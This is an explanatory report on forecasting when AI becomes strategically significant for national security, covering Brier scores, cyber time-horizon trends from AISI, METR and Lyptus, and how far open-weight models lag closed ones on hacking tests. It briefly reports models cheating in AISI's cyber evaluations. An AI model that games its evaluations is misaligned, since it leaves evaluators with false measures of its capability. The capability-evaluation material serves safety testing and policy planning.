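# Forecasting when AI capabilities will matter for national security, one to three years ahead

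## What is being forecast, and why one to three years

Forecasting AI capabilities for national security means estimating when AI systems will change what a state or an armed group can achieve, or what its opponents must do in response. Such a change is called strategic significance. Capability is a narrower term for what a system can do in tests under stated conditions. Governments need these estimates because many of their decisions on encryption, export controls or new weapons take years to carry out, while the most capable general models (frontier models) change several times a year.

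A correct judgement of today's models can therefore still mislead. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025) was written at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons for the United States. In November 2025 it reported no known AI breakthrough that could undermine US military superiority, though it listed the mathematics of codebreaking among the problems where one might come. On 5 December 2026 the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic announced that researchers testing unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Nothing suggests that the paper's judgement was wrong at the time, but a ten-year plan for secure communications based on it would have been out of date after about thirteen months.

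The US Government Accountability Office's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) puts the average time for a major weapons programme to deliver a capability at more than 12 years, and rising. Generous and colleagues cite the Columbia-class submarine, which will carry nuclear missiles. Construction of the first boat began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and the navy plans to keep the class in service until late in the century. Even modest changes to an existing warhead typically take a decade. They argue that planning on that scale has relied on a country's own weapons development keeping pace with the science that determines what an adversary might build, and that AI will end this. Their evidence is a set of scientific problems on which AI jumped ahead of the trend. One AI weather model ran 45,000 times faster than conventional simulation, a gain that hardware doubling in speed every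 18 months would not have delivered until 2045. A fast weather model is not a weapon, and because the examples were picked after AI had succeeded, they show that such jumps happen but give little idea how often.

*AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, extends the submarine example. If by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times faster than before, then by 2040 the field will have made as much progress as a century at the old rate would have brought, and the last of the twelve planned submarines will not yet have made its first deployment. The tenfold figure is an assumption chosen for illustration, but the comparison of durations doesn't depend on it, because any large change in submarine detection within a decade would come when the fleet was half-built. The two papers are hardly independent, since Jason Pruet is an author of both,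 and OpenAI sells AI.

### Four dates

A statement such as "AI will matter for cyber warfare by 2028" can refer to any of four dates. The date of demonstration is when a system first performs the task in a test. The date of reliability is when it succeeds often enough, and under difficult enough conditions, for someone to depend on it. The date of use is when a state, a company or a criminal group starts using it. The date of significance is when the strategic situation changes, because an attacker can reach targets that were out of reach before, or because a defender has to rebuild something.

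The scheme adapts one from *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), from RAND, an American policy research organisation. The paper separates three stages in forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI). It mostly uses AGI to mean AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Capability existence is when a system with the ability first exists, probably inside the company that made it. Operational deployment is when widely used products and workflows include it. Societal transformation begins when the effects on productivity, jobs, national security or geopolitics become measurable at a significant scale. Computer scientists typically forecast capability and economists typically forecast transformation, so a researcher who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs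 until 2045 may both be right.

The time between the stages is disputed. Productivity gains from electricity took two to four decades to reach American manufacturing, while ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch. Sarma and colleagues cite both cases and warn against assuming that the old gaps will hold for AI. AI researchers seem to expect a long gap. In a 2023 survey, their median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, and for the full automation of labour it was 2116. Some of the difference comes from how the questions were worded, but full automation also requires somebody to deploy the machines.

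Two changes make RAND's stages fit security questions better. The first is to separate a single success from dependable performance, since RAND's capability stage covers both and they can differ greatly. METR, a group that tests frontier models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, based on how long a human expert needs. Sarma and colleagues give METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model of late 2025, as nearly five hours at a success rate of 50 percent. The second International AI Safety Report, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (February 2026), said AI agents could reliably complete programming tasks that take a human about half an hour. The models were of roughly the same generation, and most of the tenfold difference probably comes from the success rate required. Soldiers need both reliability, which the White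 House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) defines as performing "as required, without failure, under given conditions", and robustness, its separate term for performance that holds up outside the intended conditions.

The other change concerns how widely a system must be deployed to matter. Economists care about wide use, but one intelligence service with one working system may be enough to alter a rivalry, and that service would have good reason to keep the system secret.

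A forecaster can correctly predict that an AI agent will break into a simulated company network by the end of 2027 but be wrong that the balance between attackers and defenders will shift that year. The agent may fail too often on real networks, defenders may use the same model to fix the flaws first, or the groups with a motive to attack may already have cheaper methods that work.

The dates can also come out of order. OpenAI and Anthropic report no hostile use of the cryptographic weaknesses and describe them as no immediate threat to the public. Yet both companies now plan to move their own systems to newer encryption standards in the first half of 2027, a change that had been several years away. The US National Security Agency, in a warning quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic speed up efforts to prevent cryptography attacks*, called the discoveries a "significant threat".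 Defenders already have to act, so the weaknesses became significant before any known hostile use. Outsiders cannot judge how serious they are, because the companies are withholding their methods.

A pilotless aircraft has to be reliable before anyone can use it, but AI can skip that step in the sequence for some problems. Generous and colleagues describe problems, such as codebreaking, where a solution is expensive to find but cheap to check. A very efficient team of six mathematicians might produce one promising idea a year, for perhaps a million dollars. AI agents could generate and test a thousand candidate algorithms in minutes for a few hundred dollars. On those illustrative figures, each attempt costs well under a dollar, so running the agents is worthwhile even if each attempt is a million times less likely to succeed than the team's.

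### An awkward span

Sarma and colleagues note that four frontier developers released major new models between 17 November and 11 December 2025, and that each briefly led the capability rankings before the next overtook it. Three years leave room for many such rounds but only about one American defence budget cycle. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), a cycle typically begins more than two years before the year the Pentagon spends the money, so an official who identifies a need at the start can expect funds to begin buying in the third year. Congress and the Pentagon created a faster route for prototypes and urgent equipment, but even that is meant to take five years. The Government Accountability Office found that 18 of the 40 programmes that entered this route between 2018 and 2025 began with immature technologies, which slows them down.

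The Pentagon has ways around the budget calendar. According to the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Planning, Programming, Budgeting, and Execution (PPBE)*, defenders of the budget process answer critics that the department can move money between programmes during the year and ask Congress for more. Software can also be delivered faster than hardware. In a January memorandum, the Department of War (2026), formerly the Department of Defense, told its AI office to arrange for the latest models to reach users within 30 days of public release. In June the White House gave military and intelligence agencies 120 days to revise their purchasing so that their staff no longer lag behind the public in access to models. These orders are weak evidence that staff will actually get the models faster.

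An installed model is fielded only once armed forces use it regularly, with the training and organisation that this requires. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed, compared a military that cannot absorb AI to someone at a feast with his jaw wired shut. Attackers may have an easier time, because a criminal group can subscribe to a model or download one without waiting for a budget cycle, and its first use does not have to fit any doctrine.

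Forecasting a few months ahead would be easier, but little that a government starts today will be finished by then. Forecasts ten or fifteen years ahead would suit procurement, but they have been unstable. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved thirteen years earlier, from 2060 to 2047. Planners can check forecasts for one to three years ahead soon enough to adjust. They still face what Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma, in which a government that acts too early may entrench measures that do not work, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave society exposed. Planners can ease this dilemma by choosing triggers in advance, which are observable results that would prompt a planned response.

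### Routes to significance

AI could come to matter strategically by at least six routes.

- In cyber operations, models that find and exploit software flaws could let a small team attack many more networks at once, or let defenders close the flaws first.
- In biological and chemical weapons, the fear is that a model supplies expertise that a small group lacks; several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because, as Bengio and colleagues report, tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices.
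- Codebreaking would expose protected messages and make it easier to send false ones in someone else's name.
- In intelligence analysis, AI could combine scattered, unprotected information and infer from it things that a government is trying to keep secret.
- Autonomous weapons could let a force operate more drones than it has pilots, and keep them working when an enemy jams the link to their operators.
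- Faster research could bring forward new sensors, materials and weapons, and faster research into AI itself would speed up all the other routes.

People disagree most about how AI will affect scientific research. Pruet and colleagues cite the ambition of Microsoft's chief executive to compress 250 years of chemistry and materials science into 25. They also cite the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who argue that AI could slow science down because good predictions from a wrong theory let researchers keep the theory longer. In February 2026, Pruet and colleagues thought the case that AI speeds up science was getting stronger, though they found very few measurements of the effect.

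### Probabilities and their scores

In 1961 US military planners gave the Bay of Pigs landing in Cuba roughly a 30 percent chance of success. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote to President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance", and Kennedy took this to mean the odds were good. A probability forecast guards against such misunderstandings by giving a numerical chance that a stated event will happen by a stated deadline. It also needs a resolution, which is a ruling on whether the event happened, based on criteria the organisers fix in advance.

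Whether AI has become strategically significant is harder to resolve than a test result, since two historians with all the documents might still disagree about whether a balance of power shifted in a given year. Forecasting platforms deal with this by narrowing the question. Sarma and colleagues point out that a platform has to turn "reaching AGI" into something checkable, and that because the narrower target is easier to reach, the resulting dates are probably too early for anyone with the broader idea in mind.

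Once many forecasts have resolved, one can measure calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. About four in five of the events that a well-calibrated forecaster gives an 80 percent chance will happen. Calibration alone is not much use, because someone who knows that a tenth of events of a given kind occur can answer "10 percent" every time and be perfectly calibrated without telling one case from another. A good forecaster also discriminates, giving higher probabilities to the events that happen than to those that don't.

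The Brier score rewards both qualities. For a set of N yes-or-no questions,

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Zero is perfect, and answering 50 percent to everything earns 0.25.

Suppose a forecaster gives 80 percent to an event that happens, 30 percent to one that doesn't, and 10 percent to a third that does. The squared errors are 0.04, 0.09 and 0.81, and their mean is 0.31. Although the first two forecasts were decent, the confident miss on the third makes the score worse than the 0.25 the forecaster would have got by giving every event 50 percent. If the forecaster had given the third event 40 percent, the score would have been 0.16.

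Under this rule, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes the probability is p but reports f, the expected score is p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f², which is smallest when f equals p. The rule's weakness for security questions is that it barely separates small probabilities. When an attack fails to occur, a forecast of 1 percent scores 0.0001 and a forecast of 5 percent scores 0.0025. That difference disappears in an average over dozens of questions, although a minister might well treat a fivefold difference in risk as decisive. Scores from different studies are also not always directly comparable, because the original 1950 version adds the squared errors for both outcomes, which doubles every figure.

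Intelligence agencies have scored forecasts this way before. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* recounts how the research arm of the US intelligence community funded five university groups between 2011 and 2015 to forecast hundreds of events, such as naval clashes in the South China Sea, and chose the winner by Brier score. In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) checked more than 1,500 forecasts that professional analysts in one strategic assessment unit had made over about six years, and found both calibration and discrimination to be high. Sarma and colleagues doubt that a good record on short-term questions carries over to unprecedented events, and parts of the AI problem are unprecedented.

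### What each kind of evidence observes

Sarma and colleagues find that most methods for forecasting advanced AI focus on when a capability will be demonstrated, and fewer directly forecast its deployment or effects. Much of the evidence available for security questions also focuses more on demonstrated capabilities than on their deployment or effects.

| Evidence | What it observes | Dates it bears on most |
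|---|---|---|
| Measured trends | Results of successive models on comparable tasks, and how fast they double | Demonstration; reliability, if the test demands a high success rate |
| Controlled tests | What people or AI agents achieve under set conditions, often with and without a model's help | Demonstration and reliability |
| Surveys | What researchers and security practitioners believe | Whichever date the question names |
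| Forecasting tournaments | Probabilities, and later their accuracy | Dates that a judge can settle from public facts |
| Official threat assessments | Agencies' judgements, partly from secret reporting | Use |
| Military fielding records | What armed forces bought, trained with and used | Use, and sometimes significance |
| Dated scenarios | Nothing directly; they lay out a chain of assumptions | All four, and the links between them |

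Secret work by a rival state is the hardest thing to detect with any of these. Generous and colleagues are not reassured by the lack of public announcements, because a government that made a decisive discovery would try to hide it. Pruet and colleagues add that significant discoveries could happen inside a data centre, where outsiders could observe almost nothing. Older weapons programmes, by contrast, needed missile tests and shipyards, which satellites could photograph.

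## Extrapolating measured trends in cyber capability

Several research groups test each new generation of AI models on hacking tasks and track how quickly the results improve. If the improvement has been steady, forecasters can extrapolate it over the next one to three years. Hacking suits this method better than most security subjects do, because testers can build a target, let a model attack it and check automatically whether the attack worked. The groups express their results as time horizons, a measure METR devised for software tasks.

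### Estimating a time horizon

Testers first need to know how long the tasks take people. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt each task as quickly as they can. METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, so that one very slow attempt doesn't dominate the result. For tasks without reliable timings, it relies mostly on experts' estimates.

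Next, METR runs a model six times on each of more than a hundred tasks and checks the runs for cheating. Models usually do well on short tasks and badly on long ones, so a falling curve summarises the results. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes the curve as a logistic regression on the logarithm of the human time. In symbols,

p(h) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b × log₂ h))

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time h, and a and b are the numbers that make the curve fit best. The 50 percent horizon is the length at which the curve passes through one half, which works out as 2^(a/b). The 80 percent horizon is 2^((a − 1.39)/b). It is always shorter, because the model succeeds that often only on easier tasks.

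A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours, which agents usually finish several times faster. The model's even chance of success is an average across such tasks, and its chance on individual tasks varies. METR estimated the horizon of GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, at about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon is therefore a poor guide for any particular target unless one knows which of these groups the target falls into.

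To get a trend, the forecaster plots the horizons of the leading models against their release dates and fits an exponential curve,

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/T)

where H₀ is the horizon at the start, t is the time since then and T is the doubling time. On a logarithmic scale this is a straight line with slope 1/T. Rearranging the formula gives the time until the horizon reaches some chosen length H*:

t = T × log₂(H*/H₀)

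### Published doubling times

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tracks how well frontier models perform self-contained cyber tasks, such as exploiting a flawed website or working out what a program does without its source code. In December 2025, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* showed that the length of tasks models could complete half the time had grown from less than ten minutes in early 2023 to more than an hour by mid-2025. That length doubled roughly every eight months, an estimate AISI had made in November. AISI called this an upper bound, so the true doubling time might be shorter.

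In February 2026 AISI estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months, this time at 80 percent success. The estimate covered only the period since late 2024, when companies began to release reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported the estimate in May. By then AISI had also tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and both were far above the 4.7-month and 8-month trends. AISI could not tell whether these results were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

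In the summer of 2026, AISI's *More compute, more capability* showed that the measured pace depends on how much computing testers allow, counted in tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. With 50 million tokens per task instead of the 2.5 million AISI had been allowing, the trend for models released over the previous year was about 60 percent steeper. If the 4.7-month trend steepened by that much, the doubling time would be about 2.9 months.

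Outside government, Peters (2025) applied METR's method to hacking in June 2025 and found that AI models' time horizon was doubling about every five months. This work led to the formation of Lyptus Research, an Australian non-profit, which ran a larger study with 291 tasks and ten professional security experts. Lyptus found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The best models of February 2026 had a 50 percent time horizon of about three hours.

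The two studies found similar growth rates but very different time horizons. In the earlier study, the best models had a horizon of six minutes in June 2025. Eight months of growth at a five-month doubling time would have brought that to about 18 minutes by February 2026, a tenth of what Lyptus measured. Most of that gap probably comes from different tasks and test conditions, since the earlier study gave each model a single attempt. A horizon therefore means little apart from the test that produced it, and combining figures from different groups into one trend would be misleading.

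METR's own series covers software engineering and machine learning as well as some cybersecurity. In January 2026 METR re-estimated 14 models on an enlarged set of tasks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that the new version gives a doubling time of 196 days for 2019 to 2025 (95 percent confidence interval 162 to 223 days) and 131 days since 2023 (107 to 161 days). The latest addition METR lists is an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, on 8 May 2026. METR had no figure for GPT-5.5, and it warns readers not to treat the series as a complete record of the most capable models.

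| Series | Success rate | Counting from | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, November 2025 | 50% | Early 2023 | 8 months |
| AISI, February 2026 | 80% | Late 2024 | 4.7 months |
| Lyptus, reported by The Decoder | 50% | 2019 | 9.8 months |
| Lyptus, reported by The Decoder | 50% | 2024 | 5.7 months |
| METR, software | 50% | 2019 | 6.4 months |
| METR, software | 50% | 2023 | 4.3 months |
| METR, software, calculated by AISI | 80% | Late 2024 | 4.2 months |

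In every series, the doubling time is shorter when the data start later. Progress seems to have sped up, but the table also shows that the choice of start date alone can change the estimate a lot. Some of the drop in AISI's estimate, from 8 months to 4.7, comes from leaving out the slower years before late 2024.

### A worked projection

AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, had an 80 percent horizon of 16 minutes. If the horizon of the best models doubles every eight months from that point, it will double three times in two years and reach 16 × 2³ = 128 minutes, or about 2.1 hours. If it doubles every 4.7 months, it will double about 5.1 times and reach about 9.2 hours.

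| Time after September 2025 | Doubling every 8 months | Doubling every 4.7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 29 minutes | 45 minutes |
| 12 months | 45 minutes | 1.6 hours |
| 24 months | 2.1 hours | 9.2 hours |
| 36 months | 6 hours | 54 hours |

In one projection, models can do most of a day's work after three years, and in the other they can do more than a week's. The gap grows from twofold after one year to ninefold after three because an error in the doubling time compounds. When AISI left out one model at a time, its estimate of the doubling time before Mythos Preview stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Over 36 months, even this narrow range gives projections from 39 to 117 hours of work.

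Mythos Preview appeared in April 2026, seven months after the September 2025 starting point. By then, the line that doubles every 8 months had reached 29 minutes, and the line that doubles every 4.7 months had reached 45 minutes. AISI later put the best models at roughly two hours under the same token limit, a level the two lines don't reach until August 2027 and November 2026 respectively. Even the faster line, which would have looked aggressive in February, was therefore too slow by April. Two hours looks low, if anything, because Mythos Preview had solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt. Both lines start from a single model, whereas AISI fits its trends through several, but AISI's own comparison gave the same result.

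If the calculation restarts from two hours in April 2026, the forecast still depends on the doubling time. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, projects when METR's trend will reach certain milestones, including a skilled worker's month of 167 hours. By the rearranged formula, cyber models would reach that milestone after 30 months if the horizon doubled every 4.7 months, and after 51 months if it doubled every eight. Only the faster doubling time puts the milestone within three years.

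### Errors in the measurements

Testers know least about the long tasks, which matter most for forecasting. AISI has only six tasks that take eight hours or more, and it has timed few people on them. It timed experts on a little over a third of the tasks in the whole set and used estimates for the rest.

Human task times can be wrong without distorting the trend. If every time is double what it should be, every horizon is doubled too, and the doubling time stays the same. The trend is distorted when the percentage error varies with task length. If experts overestimate long tasks by a larger percentage than short ones, models will seem to improve faster than they do. There are too few timings for the longest tasks to rule this out. METR thinks its own times are probably too long, because the people it hires know less about each task than someone who does similar work every day.

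The token limit biases the results in the other direction. AISI keeps it at 2.5 million so that it can compare old models with new ones, and accepts that this understates what the new ones can do. In its later study, AISI found that the tokens an agent needs rise roughly in line with the time a person needs. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions and a week's work takes billions. A fixed limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and the understatement grows over time. Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million lifted the horizon of the best models from about 2 hours to about 14. Lyptus saw a similar effect with OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, whose horizon, according to The Decoder, rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5 when Lyptus raised the limit from 2 million tokens to 10 million.

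The right limit on inference compute depends on the attacker. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) suggests that large budgets show what well-resourced groups could achieve, and small budgets show what everyone else could. A forecast about a foreign intelligence service should therefore use the steeper, high-budget trend, while the low-budget trend is probably more accurate for a small criminal group. The large-budget cyber tests made the task easier in one way, because the test software told the model whether each attempt had succeeded, and a real attacker may not get such clear feedback. Cheating can also inflate scores, and in July 2026 AISI reported finding it in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

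More tokens would fix the understatement if the tasks were long enough, but AISI's longest task takes an expert 12 hours. AISI found that without the token limit, models succeed so often that it cannot calculate a horizon. If a model succeeds at nearly every task, the results don't show where its success rate starts to fall, and many different logistic curves fit about equally well. The 14-hour figure is already longer than any task in the set, so it depends partly on the assumed shape of the curve.

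METR has run into the same ceiling. In January 2026 it raised its number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Its progress report for February described the enlarged set as nearly saturated, and since May METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Estimates near the ceiling are also sensitive to small technical choices. In March METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a setting that keeps fitted curves from taking extreme shapes, and the 50 percent horizons of recent models fell by up to 20 percent, while those of older models changed less. *The Customer Is the Builder* excludes any model above 16 hours. This removes unreliable points, but it also removes the strongest models, so the trend could miss a recent acceleration.

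Sarma and colleagues note that leading AI benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. A test will therefore probably saturate before it can be used to check a three-year forecast based on it. Longer tasks help for a while, but each one is expensive to build and takes an expert days to calibrate. In the RAND study *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) argue that cyber tests now need live defenders, which makes the tests harder to build and the results dependent on the defenders' skill. Another option is to change the measure. In July 2026 METR reviewed alternatives, such as the ratio of what it costs to reach a given score with an agent to what it costs with a person. That ratio is still meaningful when agents beat people at every level of spending, whereas some other comparisons with human performance no longer give an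 answer.

### Whether the pace will last

AISI writes that its exponential curve "is not a future prediction, nor a fixed law". A curve that fits the past well doesn't show when growth will slow. METR found that an exponential fitted its data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would reach infinity at a finite date. METR rejects an S-curve, in which growth eventually levels off, because it has seen no slowdown. But the early part of an S-curve looks just like an exponential, and tiny differences in the data would give very different estimates of the level at which it flattens.

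Whether the pace will last depends on what drives it. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* uses an estimate that better algorithms account for 46 percent of the growth in METR's time horizons and more computing power for the rest. If computing power stopped growing and algorithms kept improving at the same rate, the doubling time would lengthen from 131 days to about 285. It would probably lengthen further, since researchers need computing power to test new algorithms.

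An essay from early 2026, also called *METR Time Horizons*, gave a different reason to expect a slowdown. Companies had been quickly increasing their spending on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. The essay predicted that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027, once this spending made up a sizeable share of their computing costs. The slowdown has not happened yet in cyber, though the predicted period has another year left. AISI said in December that it had no evidence that the acceleration would slow down, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

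Expert judgement did no better than the curves in 2026. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released that year would break into its hardest simulated company network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two did. *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*, from the Romanian news site CursDeGuvernare, adds that progress in 2026 outran AISI's forecasts even though the institute kept revising them upwards. All these forecasts were too slow, which is a good reason to take the fast end of the range seriously. But because a handful of models caused all of the misses, they are weaker evidence that the next forecast will also be too slow.

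Defenders of the method reply that the direction of the trend matters more than the exact doubling time, and that the direction has held under every change of method so far. AISI found rapid growth whichever models, analysis choices or outside data it used. *BRIDGE* (2026) inferred the difficulty of each task from model performance, then converted difficulty into human time. It also found rapid growth, with a doubling about every six months, without timing people on the tasks it used for the forecast. METR found exponential growth in other fields too, though at very different levels.

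The agreement between studies is good evidence that the growth is not an artefact of one test. It is weaker evidence than the number of studies suggests, though, because they test many of the same models and mostly borrow METR's method. If companies have been training their models on problems that resemble test tasks, every series will be too steep. The evidence supports a doubling time of months rather than years over the recent past, but planners cannot use it to determine whether to expect a time horizon of six hours or 54.

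### From task length to strategic significance

Even if the trend continued exactly, its strategic effect could come suddenly, because an attacker on a large network has to complete every step in a chain. If there are 20 steps and a model completes each one with probability p, the whole attack succeeds with probability p²⁰. The attack then works about 1 percent of the time when p is 80 percent, 12 percent when p is 90 percent, 36 percent when p is 95 percent, and 82 percent when p is 99 percent. Steady gains on single steps therefore raise the success rate very little at first, but later make the attack reliable. Real attacks would succeed more often than this, since a model can often retry a failed step. METR makes the related point that going from 95 to 100 percent reliability can be worth far more than going from 40 to 45.

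The reliability a model needs depends on who is using it. A criminal group that sends agents against a thousand companies can make money even if nine hundred of the attacks fail. An intelligence service that wants to enter one ministry unnoticed may get only one attempt. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists among attackers' advantages that they need only one success and can choose whom to strike and when. *Tipping the Scales* (2025) observes that some attackers also lose less than defenders do when an AI tool fails. The same model could therefore matter to a ransomware gang a year or two before a hospital can trust it to reconfigure its network. A trend in the 50 percent horizon is more useful for forecasting the gang's date than the hospital's. METR does not report a 99 percent horizon, because measuring one would take many more very short tasks.

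Other features of cyber conflict could delay or cancel the effect. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* also lists advantages for defenders, who design the network, can monitor it and benefit from the time attacks take. AI erodes some of these advantages more than others. A model that does a month of an expert's work in a day leaves defenders much less time to notice an intruder, but it doesn't stop them from disconnecting a machine or restoring a backup. *Tipping the Scales* concludes that the net advantage is "not predetermined" and will vary from tool to tool. AISI says its trend does not show how these skills would fare against defended, real-world systems.

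The measured tasks leave out some of the abilities that would matter most. *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents*, from the American policy institute IAPS, considers agents that could run entire hacking campaigns without supervision and so let criminal groups and poorer states carry out sophisticated operations. Such an agent would have to stay hidden and keep itself running for weeks, as well as solve hard technical problems. A time horizon of a month would not show that a model can do this, since the horizon measures the difficulty of one self-contained task. An agent with a much shorter horizon might still be able to run a damaging campaign by stringing together many easy tasks against badly protected targets.

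Governments and companies also respond in steps, even when capability rises smoothly. They revise a risk assessment or replace a system at particular moments, often after a surprising result. Cyber capability had been rising for years when, in December 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to treat any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as outdated, as Engadget reported. The advice came after the two OpenAI models broke into AISI's test network.

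## How soon rivals and the public get the same capability

Forecasters can extrapolate the results of the best models to estimate when a system will first be able to do a task. Criminal groups and rival states usually get a comparable system later, and this lag needs its own forecast. While only one careful developer has a capability, it can choose its customers, watch for misuse and withdraw the model. Once a developer publishes an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify, nobody can recall the copies and users can remove the safeguards. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) treats the lag as time for defenders to prepare with the best closed models before equally good models become available without the safeguards.

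How soon a criminal group gets a capability usually depends on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, while for a rival state it more often depends on how far Chinese models lag behind American ones. The two lags overlap a good deal because the strongest open-weight models are Chinese.

### Measuring a lag

Testers give a new model and a series of older ones the same tasks, find the older model whose scores the new one matches, and subtract the release dates:

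lag = release date of the new open model − release date of the closed model it matches

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in April 2026. CAISI (2026) found that it performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, which came out in August 2025, so the Chinese model trailed by about eight months.

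Models do better on some tests than on others, so CAISI needs a common scale. It adapts item response theory, a method from school examinations that estimates students' ability and the questions' difficulty together. As in METR's method, the chance of success follows a logistic curve, but it depends on the model's ability minus the task's difficulty rather than on the task's length. CAISI chose the abilities and difficulties that best fitted the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. On its published scale, 200 extra points triple the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving any given task are about twelve times higher.

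The estimated lag also depends on what counts as a match. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared open-weight and closed models on an index that combines many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. That date was four months earlier on average. If the open model's estimated score must be higher than the closed model's, the average lag is six months.

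Measuring the lag day by day also avoids understating it, as measuring only on release dates would. The lag is shortest on the day an open model appears, and it grows until a better one replaces it. Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, ranked third in the world on a general index shortly after its release in July 2026. By mid-September it had fallen to ninth, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

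### Open-weight models in cyber tests

AISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. The main evidence came from 70 short tasks: 18 for people with a technical background but little security experience, 25 for apprentices, 19 for practitioners and 8 for experts. Each model had five attempts per task, under AISI's usual token limit. At every level, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, the best models of four months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

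AISI also used cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model must carry out a whole attack. One of them, The Last Ones, has 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, a lag of just under seven months. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't a leading cyber model even when it was new. AISI gives the ranges less weight because it has only a few of them. It also can't tell whether a model that stalls lacks the hacking skill for the next step or loses track of a long plan.

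Combining the two kinds of test gives a gap of 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The gap has probably narrowed, since the short tasks gave the same matches when AISI ran all 96 of them with 50 million tokens each. But the evidence comes from two models, and the new range overlaps the old one.

The open models were much cheaper to run at advertised prices. A full-length run on a range cost about $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. On tasks that both models in a pair always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 compared with $0.28 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Safeguards hardly hindered the tests. An attacker who waits half a year therefore gets a similar tool at a lower price and without supervision.

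Later in July, AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, whose weights Moonshot published soon afterwards. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones, a cyber range, on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the range in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models completed it in six and seven. In a test on 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choice on the target, the most serious result. The best closed models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports a similar pattern in separate tests, where Kimi K3 clearly improved on GLM-5.2 but had no verified solutions in the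 hardest set.

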